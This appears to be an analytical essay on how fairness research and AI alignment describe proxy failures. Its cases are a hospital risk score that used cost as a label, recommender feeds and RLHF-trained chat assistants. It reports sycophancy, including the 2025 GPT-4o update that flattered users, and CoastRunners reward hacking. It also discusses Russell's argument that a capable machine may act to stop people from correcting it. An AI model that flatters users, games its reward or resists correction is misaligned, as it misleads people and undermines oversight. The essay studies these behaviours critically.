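The office worries mainly that the threat of lawsuits pushes employers to make decisions by race. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after White candidates did better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination. Barocas and Selbst had anticipated the difficulty, writing that corrections made to a model's results after the fact would be on "legally and politically disputed terrain".

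Replacing a bad label seems legally safer because it doesn't require treating anyone differently by race. But the Office of Legal Counsel also counts a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The same new label might therefore be lawful if an employer adopted it to measure performance better, but legally suspect if the goal was to hire more Black applicants. This now gives anyone in the United States who wants a label changed a practical reason to call the fault a measurement error.

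The law has changed most in health care, where it was already weaker. In a 2001 Supreme Court case, individuals lost the right to bring disparate-impact claims under Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers programs receiving federal money (LeadingAge, 2026). So even in 2019, a patient whom the cost label kept out of a care program could not have sued the hospital for disparate impact under Title VI. Only the government could have acted, and in July 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI rules.

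HHS will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination, but in a case like the hospital's, investigators could find a disparity and still be unable to establish a violation. The software left out race, much of the industry used the same label, and the audit found no sign that anyone had chosen that label to exclude Black patients.

Another federal rule does mention software. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nondiscrimination in the use of patient care decision support tools*, as it stood in February 2026, forbids health providers to discriminate through such tools and requires them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and certain other traits. That duty would have covered the hospital's software, which used age and sex. But the software's racial bias came from the label, so a provider who checked only the inputs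 would have seen that race was not among them and might have been reassured.

Title VII is still in force. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) notes that workers can still bring their own disparate-impact cases and that the Justice Department's opinion does not bind courts. California, Illinois, New Jersey and New York have written the doctrine into state law. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, people can also still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, although the housing department has proposed withdrawing its regulation on them. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, opposed that proposal, arguing that rent-screening algorithms hurt poor communities of color without any explicit "discriminatory intent".

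Researchers can still compare groups without a legal claim, as long as somebody keeps the records. For now, the agencies that dropped disparate impact under Title VI still expect the organizations they fund to keep data on race, because it can help prove intent. But the EEOC separately plans to stop requiring employers to keep data that would let anyone analyze their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnicity. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026) warns that this plan and a related one could remove the main federal mandate to collect such data about applicants. As of October 2026, the EEOC had not opened the plan for public comment. If it goes through, it would make bad labels harder to detect than the loss of enforcement would, because people need the data to measure a gap before they can bring it to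 court.

Federal agencies have also withdrawn advice unrelated to quotas. The EEOC's guidance on criminal records cautioned employers that an arrest alone doesn't establish that a crime took place, but the commission rescinded the whole document on October 28, 2026 (Duane Morris, *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote*, 2026).

### Whether the label or racism was the cause

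Courts ask whether an employer has a good enough reason for a practice, but the sociologist Ruha Benjamin asked why the hospital's data looked as they did. Her commentary, *Assessing Risk, Automating Racism*, appeared in the same 2019 issue of *Science* as the audit and praised it. Most analysts can't see inside commercial software, she wrote, but this team had identified the exact mechanism and shown that a "seemingly benign choice of label" could threaten lives.

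Benjamin objected to how the researchers explained Black patients' lower costs. In her words, Black patients do not "cost less" so much as they "are valued less". The researchers had pointed to something about how Black patients and the health system interact. She replied that the cause was racism, both in institutions and between people. She also rejected talk of Black patients' lack of trust in doctors, because it treated the patients as the problem rather than the medical industry's record.

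Benjamin illustrated this by imagining a different history for Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 in pain and bleeding, and who died of cancer. The real hospital put her in a segregated ward. In Benjamin's version, the hospital has no segregated ward and triages all patients with the same software, which predicts cost. Because hospitals have spent little on Black patients, the software underestimates the care Lacks needs, the staff send her home, and she still dies. Nobody in the imagined hospital has to be prejudiced, because segregation has already shaped the data. Benjamin calls such systems the "New Jim Code", after the Jim Crow laws that enforced segregation.

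Her claim is causal. She argues that if institutions valued Black people more, they would spend as much on them as on others, and the same software "might work similarly for all." The example of two invented patient groups in the discussion of formal models supports her claim. If group B received all the care it needed, ranking by cost would give each group 200 of the 400 places, as ranking by need does.

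Mullainathan (2019), who co-wrote the audit, had already traced the racial gap to the algorithm's objective in a talk that March, *Discrimination by Algorithm and People*. He argued that the algorithm's variables and inner workings weren't to blame. The team's retrained models support him, because changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the top group without any change in society.

Both views can be right, since the gap depended on both unequal spending and a label that treated spending as need. Removing either would have closed most of it. A better label would get more Black patients who are sick into one program, but it wouldn't provide the surgery and specialist visits that other patients get and they don't. Equal care would provide those, but no software team can deliver it. Even with equal care, total cost would be a poor guide to which patients a nurse could help.

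Mullainathan also considered why anyone had picked cost. One explanation was to "follow the money", since hospitals and insurers care about dollars while society cares about health. The other was misunderstanding, since health policy researchers, who have no such financial interest, also write about health but measure dollars. He leaned toward misunderstanding because the manufacturer had been responsive and, he said, was going to start rolling out a repaired version.

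That evidence looks weaker now, because Obermeyer could not tell the Senate in 2024 whether the repaired version was on sale. A company may also study a problem quickly but change its product slowly, especially if its customers like the product as it is. The policy researchers' habit supports Mullainathan's theory better, because profit can't explain it. Benjamin's explanation is closer to Mullainathan's than her tone suggests. She blamed designers who "are not thinking carefully about systemic racism", which is also a kind of misunderstanding, though she thought designers had a duty to avoid it.

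In some cases, changing the label wouldn't help. Barocas and Selbst give an example in a footnote to their testimony. Suppose a workplace's hostility to women makes them less productive. The company's records measure their work correctly, so the label is not biased, but a model trained on those records will still turn away women who would have done well in a better workplace. The employer wanted to predict performance and did so, so "wrong objective" leaves out the injustice, which is the hostility that lowered the women's performance. Barocas and Selbst suggest changing the workplace through training, family-friendly policies and a more welcoming culture.

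In *Racism In, Racism Out*, published in the magazine of the activist group Science for the People, LaRock and Batorsky (2021) go further than Benjamin. They class the hospital repair as "careful construction", a technical adjustment that leaves a racist and profit-driven system unchanged. They complain that the audit paper "largely ignore[s]" structural causes, which is a little unfair because the paper does discuss them briefly. Their criticism of the arrangement behind the repair is stronger. The collaboration was unpaid, which avoids one conflict of interest, but the company could still decide whether the work continued. They want mandatory, independent audits before deployment, and point out that the claims data needed for one existed before the hospital used the software.

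They also want institutions to consider not using an algorithm at all, as Somerville, Massachusetts, did when it banned its own government from using facial recognition. If a care program with limited places did the same, somebody would still have to choose the patients.

Mullainathan answers such proposals with an earlier study, in which he and a colleague sent employers thousands of résumés under names that sounded Black or White. Résumés with White-sounding names got about 50 percent more callbacks. He could detect that bias but couldn't fix the managers who had it, whereas a team can inspect an algorithm, test it by changing its inputs, and fix it for every user. Amazon reportedly abandoned a hiring algorithm because it was sexist. In his reading of the news reports, the algorithm was trained to predict how people had treated past résumés, so scrapping it left the company with the sexist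 process it had learned from. He concluded that a discriminating algorithm is a sign of a discriminating institution. Benjamin concluded the same, so she could accept his point entirely.

### Whose aims the system serves

When critics attacked the hospital software, UnitedHealth replied that it predicted cost, as designed. The company was in effect denying any misalignment. If alignment means that a system does what its owner intends, this may be a good defense, and better alignment would only make the software better at predicting cost. Calling the failure an injustice makes a different complaint on behalf of the patients left out, which is that the aim itself wronged them.

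How often this argument applies depends on how often owners get what they want from a bad proxy. Barocas and Selbst thought that even an employer that cares only about profit has a reason to correct a faulty model, because the model makes it overlook good workers. But they added that employers may only go so far voluntarily, and that the remaining cases might need action from Congress.

Some of the failures in earlier sections also served the system's owner badly, and "misaligned" is a fair description of them. A hospital that wanted only to save money would have done better to predict avoidable cost than total cost, and Facebook's data scientists reported that removing points for the "angry" reaction improved the feed without reducing activity. But the universities that split one needy student's scholarship among four wealthier students were well served, and Facebook's leaders got what they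 wanted when they agreed to the next change only if it didn't reduce engagement. In these cases the ownership argument is correct, and a system that followed its owner's wishes more faithfully would make things worse for the people who object.

Many products also serve the purposes of more than one party. The hospital and the maker of its software could intend the same score for different purposes.

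Under the third step of a Title VII disparate-impact case, a worker has to offer an alternative that serves the employer's purpose equally well. Workers can therefore demand a fairer way to reach the employer's goal, but they cannot demand a different goal as long as the employer's is related to the job. Supporters of disparate-impact law rarely stress this limit. If the same test governed the hospital, the outcome would depend on who got to state the hospital's purpose. If that purpose was to forecast spending, the model trained on chronic conditions would be a worse alternative and the complaint would fail. The complaint would succeed if the purpose was to find sick patients, because the same model would then be a better alternative.

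The legal version of the injustice account is therefore quite close to an account of misspecification, because it does not challenge most of the owner's aims. Benjamin's version is not close to one, because she wants the public to be able to hold institutions accountable for producing risk in the first place, which includes asking whether an insurer should try to minimize spending at all.

An alignment researcher can answer that the owner was never the only party who mattered. If misspecification includes a gap between a system's objective and what society wants, UnitedHealth's defense fails. But that definition doesn't settle whose claims should prevail when they conflict, so it leaves the political disagreement unresolved. Mullainathan saw some good in having to face that disagreement. He told his audience that human institutions benefit from a "shroud of ambiguity" about their trade-offs,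 which an algorithm removes because somebody has to write down its objective. In the cases he had studied, fairness required sacrificing little of the algorithm's other benefits. In a simulation of bail decisions in New York, an algorithm that released every racial group at the same rate still achieved almost all of the reduction in crime or jailing that an unconstrained one did. Where fairness does conflict with other goals, he expected an argument about how much equity to seek and what to give up for it, and thought that "the system" didn't want to have that argument.

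### Distrust of claims about catastrophe

Some fairness researchers have also objected to the alignment account because of the predictions about superintelligent machines that accompany it. On June 25, 2016, four days after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared online, the New York Times published "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem" by Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft. Crawford called the worry about superintelligent machines a distraction from the discrimination that engineers were already building into software. She argued that the people who worried most loudly were affluent white men, and that people who faced discrimination were already under threat. She named Bostrom and Elon Musk among the worried, but she was not criticizing "Concrete Problems", which is mostly about accidents such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase. Still, her article shows that some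 of the hostility already existed when alignment researchers published work that fairness researchers might have welcomed.

The dispute became more bitter after Google parted with the leaders of its Ethical AI team. LaRock and Batorsky write that the company forced Timnit Gebru to resign in December 2020, after a conflict over a paper on the risks of large language models, and dismissed Margaret Mitchell two months later when she criticized its conduct. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", was published in 2021.

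In March 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute cited the paper in support of a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Mitchell and their co-authors Emily Bender and Angelina McMillan-Major replied in a public statement. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but rejected its focus on hypothetical "powerful digital minds". They were concerned about the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power, and they blamed the companies that build and deploy the systems. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna extended the criticism in their book *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that those who promise superintelligence and those who fear it promote the same exaggerated view of AI.

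These texts argue that talk of catastrophe takes attention away from people who are already being harmed. They also argue that it excuses the makers of the machine by presenting the machine itself as the danger. Neither argument shows whether the catastrophe could happen, since a true warning can distract people as easily as a false one.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the argument about attention in "Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms" (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, they showed participants news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about the immediate harms to begin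 with.

This is good evidence that such messages don't distract ordinary readers from present harms, at least right after they read a headline. It doesn't show whether the messages distract legislatures, newspapers or funders. A survey respondent can rate every risk as serious, but a committee that spends its only hearing of the month on one risk has no time left for the others. Experiments of this kind can't measure that loss of time, and the counts of papers and co-authors don't either.

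The federal retreat from disparate impact is a partial test of whether worry about superintelligence weakens protection against the harms that fairness researchers study. It is the largest recent loss of legal protection against those harms. The Office of Legal Counsel, HHS and the Federal Trade Commission explained their reasons at length, and all cited the limits of the statutes and the danger of pushing organizations into decisions based on race. None cited the threat of superintelligence. Public worry about superintelligence may still have drawn away people who would otherwise have defended the doctrine, but there is no evidence for this, and opposition to disparate impact is decades older than the worry.

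The argument about responsibility is harder to test and in some ways stronger. The experiments measured how worried people were, not whom they would hold to account. Many warnings about misaligned AI put the blame on its makers, so the shift in blame isn't inevitable. But the fairness researchers' suspicion of the companies doesn't depend on that shift. LaRock and Batorsky are just as suspicious of the Partnership on AI, an industry-backed body that promotes the responsible use of algorithms today. They argue that Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft supported it to avoid regulation while expanding the market for their products. They don't mention catastrophe in their article, and complain instead that companies were choosing which of their own harms to discuss.

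## The case for calling them alignment failures

By 2021, some of the people who built and studied feeds were calling the problem misalignment, and a few researchers with ties to both alignment and fairness research were pointing out what that word omits. Their papers help show what the alignment description adds to the fairness researchers' account, and how much of the argument for AI catastrophe someone who accepts that description must also accept.

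### Recommenders as an alignment problem

In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray and colleagues start from a standard definition of alignment, under which an AI system is aligned if its behavior fits the values of its principal, the party it acts for. A feed acts for several parties, so they define the "recommender alignment problem" as aligning recommendations with the goals of users, system designers and society as a whole. The definition doesn't specify whose goals should take priority when they conflict.

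The paper describes real systems that companies changed to serve some value other than engagement. The simplest case is clickbait. Early recommenders ranked items by predicted clicks, which rewarded catchy titles on poor articles. Yahoo and Facebook then tried measures that were harder to game. Both used dwell time, which is how long a reader stays on a page before returning to the feed, and Facebook also compared a post's clicks with its shares. These measures still missed a lot of clickbait, so Facebook and the news app Flipboard had people label examples and trained classifiers to recognize the rest.

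Spotify's case is about fairness to musicians. A few stars tend to get most of the attention on a music service, but the company needs lesser-known artists to stay. Spotify defined a playlist as fair if it contains songs by artists at different levels of popularity.

Stray and colleagues find that in most of their cases, designers notice a problem, build a labeled dataset that defines it, and adjust the ranking to produce more or less of what was labeled. This routine works, but it is slow and addresses problems only after they appear. It also favors the problems that designers and their friends run into, and the designers' own moral views. Crawford made a similar complaint about affluent white men, but she was attacking people who worried about superintelligence, whereas Stray and colleagues borrow their methods from alignment research.

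They would rather involve the people affected. In one project they describe, the drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a volunteer food delivery service each helped build a model of their own preferences. The models then voted on how the service should match donations to recipients. The project's researchers reported that the resulting algorithm improved the distribution of food and that people considered it fairer.

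The paper also shows the risk of relying on companies' own accounts. It lists Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" metric among the changes meant to promote good outcomes and describes it as an explicit proxy for well-being, though it notes that Facebook had published no data on the results. Some data appeared a few months later in Haugen's documents.

*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) went further in joining the fields by treating alignment, fairness, well-being and human rights as overlapping ways of talking about values, meaning what people consider important in life. Its 21 authors included academics and staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC.

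People asked them why they wrote about values rather than harms. They reply that a list of harms doesn't specify what an engineer should build, since a news feed that excludes every falsehood still has to rank the true stories by something. They cite Mullainathan and Obermeyer's paper on mismeasured proxies, alongside work on AI alignment, to show that objectives are difficult to specify. They evidently saw the hospital's label and a feed's ranking objective as examples of the same problem.

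"Values" is a gentler word than "harm" or "injustice", and it may have helped people whose employers run recommenders to sign the paper. The researchers also tested their list of values on about 40 members of the Partnership on AI, which LaRock and Batorsky accused of helping companies avoid regulation. Still, the paper covers hard cases, such as whether a recommender that can infer an eating disorder should refuse to show the user the dieting videos they want.

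### Russell's claim that feeds make people predictable

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes a much stronger claim in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He argues that an algorithm built to maximize clicks learns to change users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. People with extreme political views are more predictable, he says, so the algorithm pushes users toward extremes. He presents this as misalignment already happening on a large scale, with consequences that include the resurgence of fascism.

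Part of this has good support. The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues showed that X's feed can change users' opinions, but it didn't measure whether their clicks had become easier to predict.

The idea that algorithms change people because doing so increases clicks has less support. Suppose a recommender can show a user cooking videos, which she clicks half the time, or angry political videos, which she clicks 40 percent of the time at first. After ten political videos, her tastes have shifted and she clicks 80 percent of them. A system trained only to get the next click would always show her cooking videos. Over 100 videos, though, cooking would get an average of 50 clicks and politics 76, so a system trained to maximize that total would show her politics, even though it would get one fewer click from the first ten videos.

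If she had clicked 60 percent of the political videos from the start, both systems would have shown them to her. Extreme content in a feed is therefore poor evidence for Russell's mechanism, because a system that optimizes only for immediate clicks would also show such content whenever it drew them. Better evidence would be a recommender that trades clicks now for more later, and the field experiments on feeds didn't test for this. Companies can train such a system. In 2018, Facebook engineers described using reinforcement learning, which can reward an action for its later effects, to decide which notifications to send. That doesn't show that the notifications changed anyone's tastes.

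A weaker version of the claim does not require the system to plan long-term. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that behavior and preferences influence each other. A system that keeps promoting whatever a person last clicked can therefore shift their tastes, even if it gains nothing from the shift. The paper adds that companies largely stopped using people's own ratings of content because the ratings were worse at predicting behavior. This version fits the evidence from X better than Russell's does, but it treats the change in tastes as a side effect rather than a strategy, so it is a much less alarming precedent for more capable systems.

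### Gabriel's question about whose values count

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, addresses the question that the definition of recommender alignment leaves open. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), he divides alignment into a technical part, how to get a system to follow some set of values, and a normative part, which values those should be and who may decide. Some researchers hope to solve the technical part first and add the values later. Gabriel doubts that the parts separate so cleanly, because the method may limit which values a system can follow. Reinforcement learning maximizes a total, so it suits moral theories that do the same. It is harder to see how it could respect rights, which are supposed to hold however much violating them would increase the total.

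Ranking formulas have the same problem. In a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can outweigh any fixed penalty. Facebook's staff saw a version of this when posts with enormous scores stayed at the top of the feed even after the company halved their scores.

Gabriel then lists six things that "aligned" could mean. The table applies his list to the hospital software that predicted cost, but the verdicts in the last column are not his.

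| Goal of alignment | What the system does | Was the cost score aligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Yes, its makers told it to predict cost |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | No, if the hospital meant to find the sickest patients |
| Revealed preferences | What my behavior suggests I want | Partly, since bills reflect the care patients sought as well as the care they were offered |
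| Informed preferences | What I would want if rational and informed | Probably not, since a patient who knew how ill they were might want more care |
| Interests | What is objectively good for me | No, for the sicker patients it ranked too low |
| Values | What it morally ought to do | Depends on whose moral beliefs count |

UnitedHealth and its critics could both have used the word "alignment" correctly and still disagreed, because the company was thinking of the first row and the critics were thinking of the last two.

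Gabriel's objection to revealed preferences is close to the fairness researchers' argument. He cites the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with few opportunities may come to accept their situation and want less. An AI system that learns from their behavior would act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". Benjamin would reject part of this, since she objected to explaining Black patients' low costs by something in the patients themselves. Sen at least traces the low demand to how people have been treated.

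Gabriel concludes that the main task is to find principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than to identify the true moral theory. *Justice After Identity* (2026) takes up his point about disagreement and warns that a system can reflect majority values while imposing serious burdens on minorities. A feed aligned with its average user could promote a joke that pleases ninety people and humiliates ten. Neither paper resolves these questions, but both treat them as part of the alignment problem, which answers the complaint that "alignment" is only about obeying the owner.

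### Choices made during design

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, treat alignment and fairness research as partial answers to the same difficulty, which is that nobody has a clear standard for when an AI system is safe. Gilbert was then at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded, so this wasn't a criticism from people unfamiliar with alignment research. They describe three responses:

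- Alignment researchers assume that people's preferences have a definite structure, and try to learn it from behavior. This works badly where behavior is hard to observe, or where observing it means surveillance.
- Critics such as Benjamin stress that no formal description can capture everything people value, and that communities should be able to refuse a system. Refusal doesn't by itself produce a fairer society.
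- Researchers at FAccT build tools that measure and reduce bias between groups. Somebody still has to decide what counts as fair in each setting.

All three rest on a distinction between questions whose answer is unknown and questions that have no agreed answer. Which patients have the most chronic conditions is a factual question, and a better model can help answer it. No amount of data can settle whether a care program should favor the sickest patients or the ones a nurse could help most. Dobbe and colleagues call such decisions "hard choices", a term from the philosopher Ruth Chang, and argue that developers shouldn't make them alone.

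They look for these choices throughout a system's development. At the start, someone decides who helps define the problem, and at CarCorp the borrowers had no part in it. Later, someone decides what the model can represent, which at CarCorp was limited to the credit scores the company happened to have. During testing, it is easy to confuse whether the system meets its specification with whether it works safely in practice. The hospital software largely met its specification but was unsafe in use.

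After a system is released, the issue is whether people can leave or object. A Facebook user can leave but will lose touch with friends, while a patient can avoid a hospital's risk score only by changing hospitals.

This is the most complete attempt to join the two descriptions, but Dobbe and colleagues present their framework as conceptual and don't test it on a working system. The framework also depends heavily on "feedback channels" through which people can dissent. Facebook had such a channel for its own employees, and some of them objected to its ranking in writing, but they didn't have the power to change it.

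### When the accident was not a malfunction

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) tests three categories from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) against failures involving real products. It is a workshop paper written several years before 2024.

Raji and Dobbe illustrate one category, negative side effects, with an example from recommender systems. Netflix released members' viewing records for its million-dollar prediction contest. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed how to break the anonymity of the data, members sued, and the company canceled its next contest. Raji and Dobbe argue that Netflix benefited from better recommendations while its subscribers lost privacy. They doubt that the company would have compromised without the unusually strong protection US law gives to records of what people watch. They contrast this with screen addiction, which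 carried less legal risk and, when they wrote, had not led companies to make meaningful changes.

Another category is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising a system when checking its results is slow or expensive. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million over five years on a system built on IBM's Watson to advise cancer doctors. Privacy law kept Watson from using patient records, so it learned from official guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to help, and the project ended before any doctor trusted it with a real patient. This was a proxy failure in the usual sense, because published evidence stood in for clinical experience.

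Critics mainly object to how "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) defines an accident. Under its definition, a designer has an objective in mind, but the system built for it produces "harmful and unexpected results". This excludes harm that the designer expected and accepted. Facebook's ranking in 2018 might meet the definition, but not after executives had read the internal research and weighed the fixes against engagement.

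This is a fair description of the definition's limits, but a weaker criticism, because the 2016 paper set out to cover accidents and not every harm from AI. Raji and Dobbe also leave out reward hacking, the one of the paper's five problems closest to the choice of a proxy. Their cases show that the alignment vocabulary of 2016 was incomplete, but they don't test the part that best fits feeds and risk scores. Dobbe (2025) later took the same interest in whole systems in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a response to the International AI Safety Report.

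### What each description misses

Calling a failure misalignment draws attention to the gap between what a system optimizes for and what somebody wanted. That is useful to an engineer, but the description can be complete without naming who chose the objective, who profited from it or who was harmed. It also suggests a mistake, even when the system did what its owner wanted.

The word "injustice" brings in the people that "misalignment" leaves out, but researchers who look for injustice by comparing groups can overlook a harm that everyone shares. They would have found little wrong with the Watson project if its advice was equally unhelpful to all patients. A hospital that cared only about the racial gap might have closed it and still left out sick White patients. This is a weakness of comparing groups more than of the idea of injustice, since people can reasonably call a company unjust if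 it profits by wasting everyone's time.

People also look for different remedies depending on which description they use. An engineering team can provide the remedy for misalignment, which is a better objective and ways to check it, but remedying an injustice means changing who has the authority to set the objective, and that usually takes a law or a regulator. The hospital case needed both a better label and a way to make sure customers received it.

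### Chat assistants trained on approval

Chat assistants have given both fields a new proxy to study. Developers commonly train an assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The developers want helpful and truthful answers, but the comparisons only measure which answers people approve of.

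People like being agreed with, so an assistant can earn approval through sycophancy, which means agreeing with users when they are wrong. Suppose raters comparing an agreeable answer with an accurate one choose the agreeable answer 60 percent of the time. In the usual model of such choices, the difference between the two answers' rewards is:

reward difference = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

Suppose also that the assistant was equally likely to give either answer before this training. Developers normally add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the assistant's earlier behavior. The best policy under that penalty gives the agreeable answer with odds of:

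e^(0.41 / β) to 1

When β is 1, the assistant agrees 60 percent of the time, like the raters. At 0.5 it agrees 69 percent of the time, and at 0.1 it agrees 98 percent of the time. Lowering β turns the raters' mild preference into almost constant agreement, even though the raters' views haven't changed.

Measurements suggest that real training data has this flaw. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) summarizes a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found sycophancy in five leading assistants across varied writing tasks. People's recorded preferences also tended to favor answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones, and the researchers concluded that the preference data were probably part of the cause of the sycophancy.

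The best-known case is from April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after releasing it. In a post that May, "Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy", the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

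OpenAI's own tests had looked good, and the users who tried the new version before launch liked it. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users. User approval had already helped train the model, so checking approval again before launch could hardly expose the fault in training on it. Passi and Barocas had described the same problem in ordinary prediction. OpenAI's account is weaker evidence for the claim about objectives than the hospital experiment, because it comes from the company alone and several things changed at once.

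Users disagree about the cause of sycophancy much as researchers do. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) quotes some who regard it as a by-product of training, because human evaluators reward answers that validate them. Others call it a business decision to keep people engaged, as on social networks. OpenAI's quick reversal suggests that the company didn't want flattery that obvious, but it may still have had a commercial incentive to keep a milder amount that few people would notice.

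Sycophancy may also cause harm that no rating of an answer could record. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), whose title gives its main finding, compares an assistant that affirms the user's views with a neutral one and, in two of its studies, with one that challenges them. If the finding holds up, people may enjoy each conversation with the assistant but get less from their friends. The paper also notes that researchers have used "sycophancy" for different things, including agreement with false claims, support for a user's side in a personal quarrel and failure to question how a user frames a problem. An assistant that improves on one measure may not improve on the others.

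A 60 percent preference for the agreeable answer could mean that everyone prefers it slightly more often than not, or that 60 percent of people always prefer it and 40 percent never do. If the reward model doesn't take into account who gave each rating, it scores the answers the same way in both cases, and the assistant then agrees with everybody. In the first case the harm is spread evenly, and "misaligned" describes it well. In the second, the harm falls on a minority whose assistant was trained to other people's preferences, which is the kind of harm fairness researchers look for.

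Researchers have begun to study this variation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) examines how people evaluate sycophantic assistants in everyday tasks. It cites Sharma's study and "What Do People Actually Want From AI?", a paper from the 2026 FAccT conference that maps differences in people's preferences.

### How far these failures support the argument for catastrophe

The argument for catastrophic risk starts from the same fault that the hospital audit found. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, writes that "all that is needed to assure catastrophe" is a highly competent machine and people who can't specify their preferences completely and correctly. He argues that outside the laboratory, people will almost never write down a complete objective, and that a more capable machine will pursue the incomplete one to results nobody wanted. He adds that the machine may also act in advance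 to stop anyone from interfering, because interference would keep it from its objective.

Everyday proxy failures are strong evidence for the first step. Optum, YouTube, Facebook and OpenAI all had skilled staff and plenty of data, and each chose a target that missed something important.

They provide much less support for the second step, because most of these systems were narrow predictors. The hospital software only produced a number for each patient, so it couldn't have kept patients away from the doctor to make their bills easier to forecast. Its failure was also foreseeable, since anyone who knew that Black patients got less care for the same illness could have worked out that a cost label would understate their needs.

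Systems that choose their own actions can surprise people more. Gabriel describes an agent trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of finishing the race. The designers had specified the score themselves and still hadn't foreseen the loop. This is better evidence for the second step than risk scores are, but it comes from a game, where the designers could see what had gone wrong and the mistake did no harm. An agent that writes software or sends messages has far more possible actions than the boat, and its owners can't watch all of them.

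The hospital and feed cases don't support the third step. The software did nothing to prevent people from changing the label or the weights, and OpenAI could withdraw its update within days. Both Russell and a skeptic about catastrophe would have expected all of this, including the original harm, so it does little to decide between them.

The everyday cases do offer evidence about the people who would have to step in. Raji and Dobbe describe a Tesla driver who died in 2016 even though he had a working override. US investigators found that he had relied too heavily on the automation and that the car had no effective way to keep him engaged. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could have reviewed how operators behaved, but rarely did. The doctors in the hospital audit barely corrected the score. An off switch protects people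 only if someone notices the danger in time and is willing to use it, and Facebook's executives showed that people can notice a danger without acting on it.

The fairness researchers' evidence helps the case for catastrophic risk most here, although few of them collected it for that purpose, because it undermines the reply that people will fix a bad objective once they see the harm. But the evidence shows negligence and conflicting interests, not a machine that prevents correction. Someone can therefore call the hospital software misaligned, and expect companies to be slow to repair the next such system, without accepting that advanced AI will escape human control. Supporting that further claim would take evidence about how capable agents behave when people try to correct them.

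The fairness literature also raises a problem for Russell's proposed remedy. He wants machines that are uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from human behavior. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. But a machine that inferred patients' needs from their past use of health care would repeat the hospital's error. Russell accepts that behavior is an imperfect guide, since a chess player who loses didn't want to lose. He also accepts that culture and propaganda shape people's preferences to suit those in power. A machine built to his design would have to recognize when people's choices reflect what they have learned not to ask for rather than what they want.
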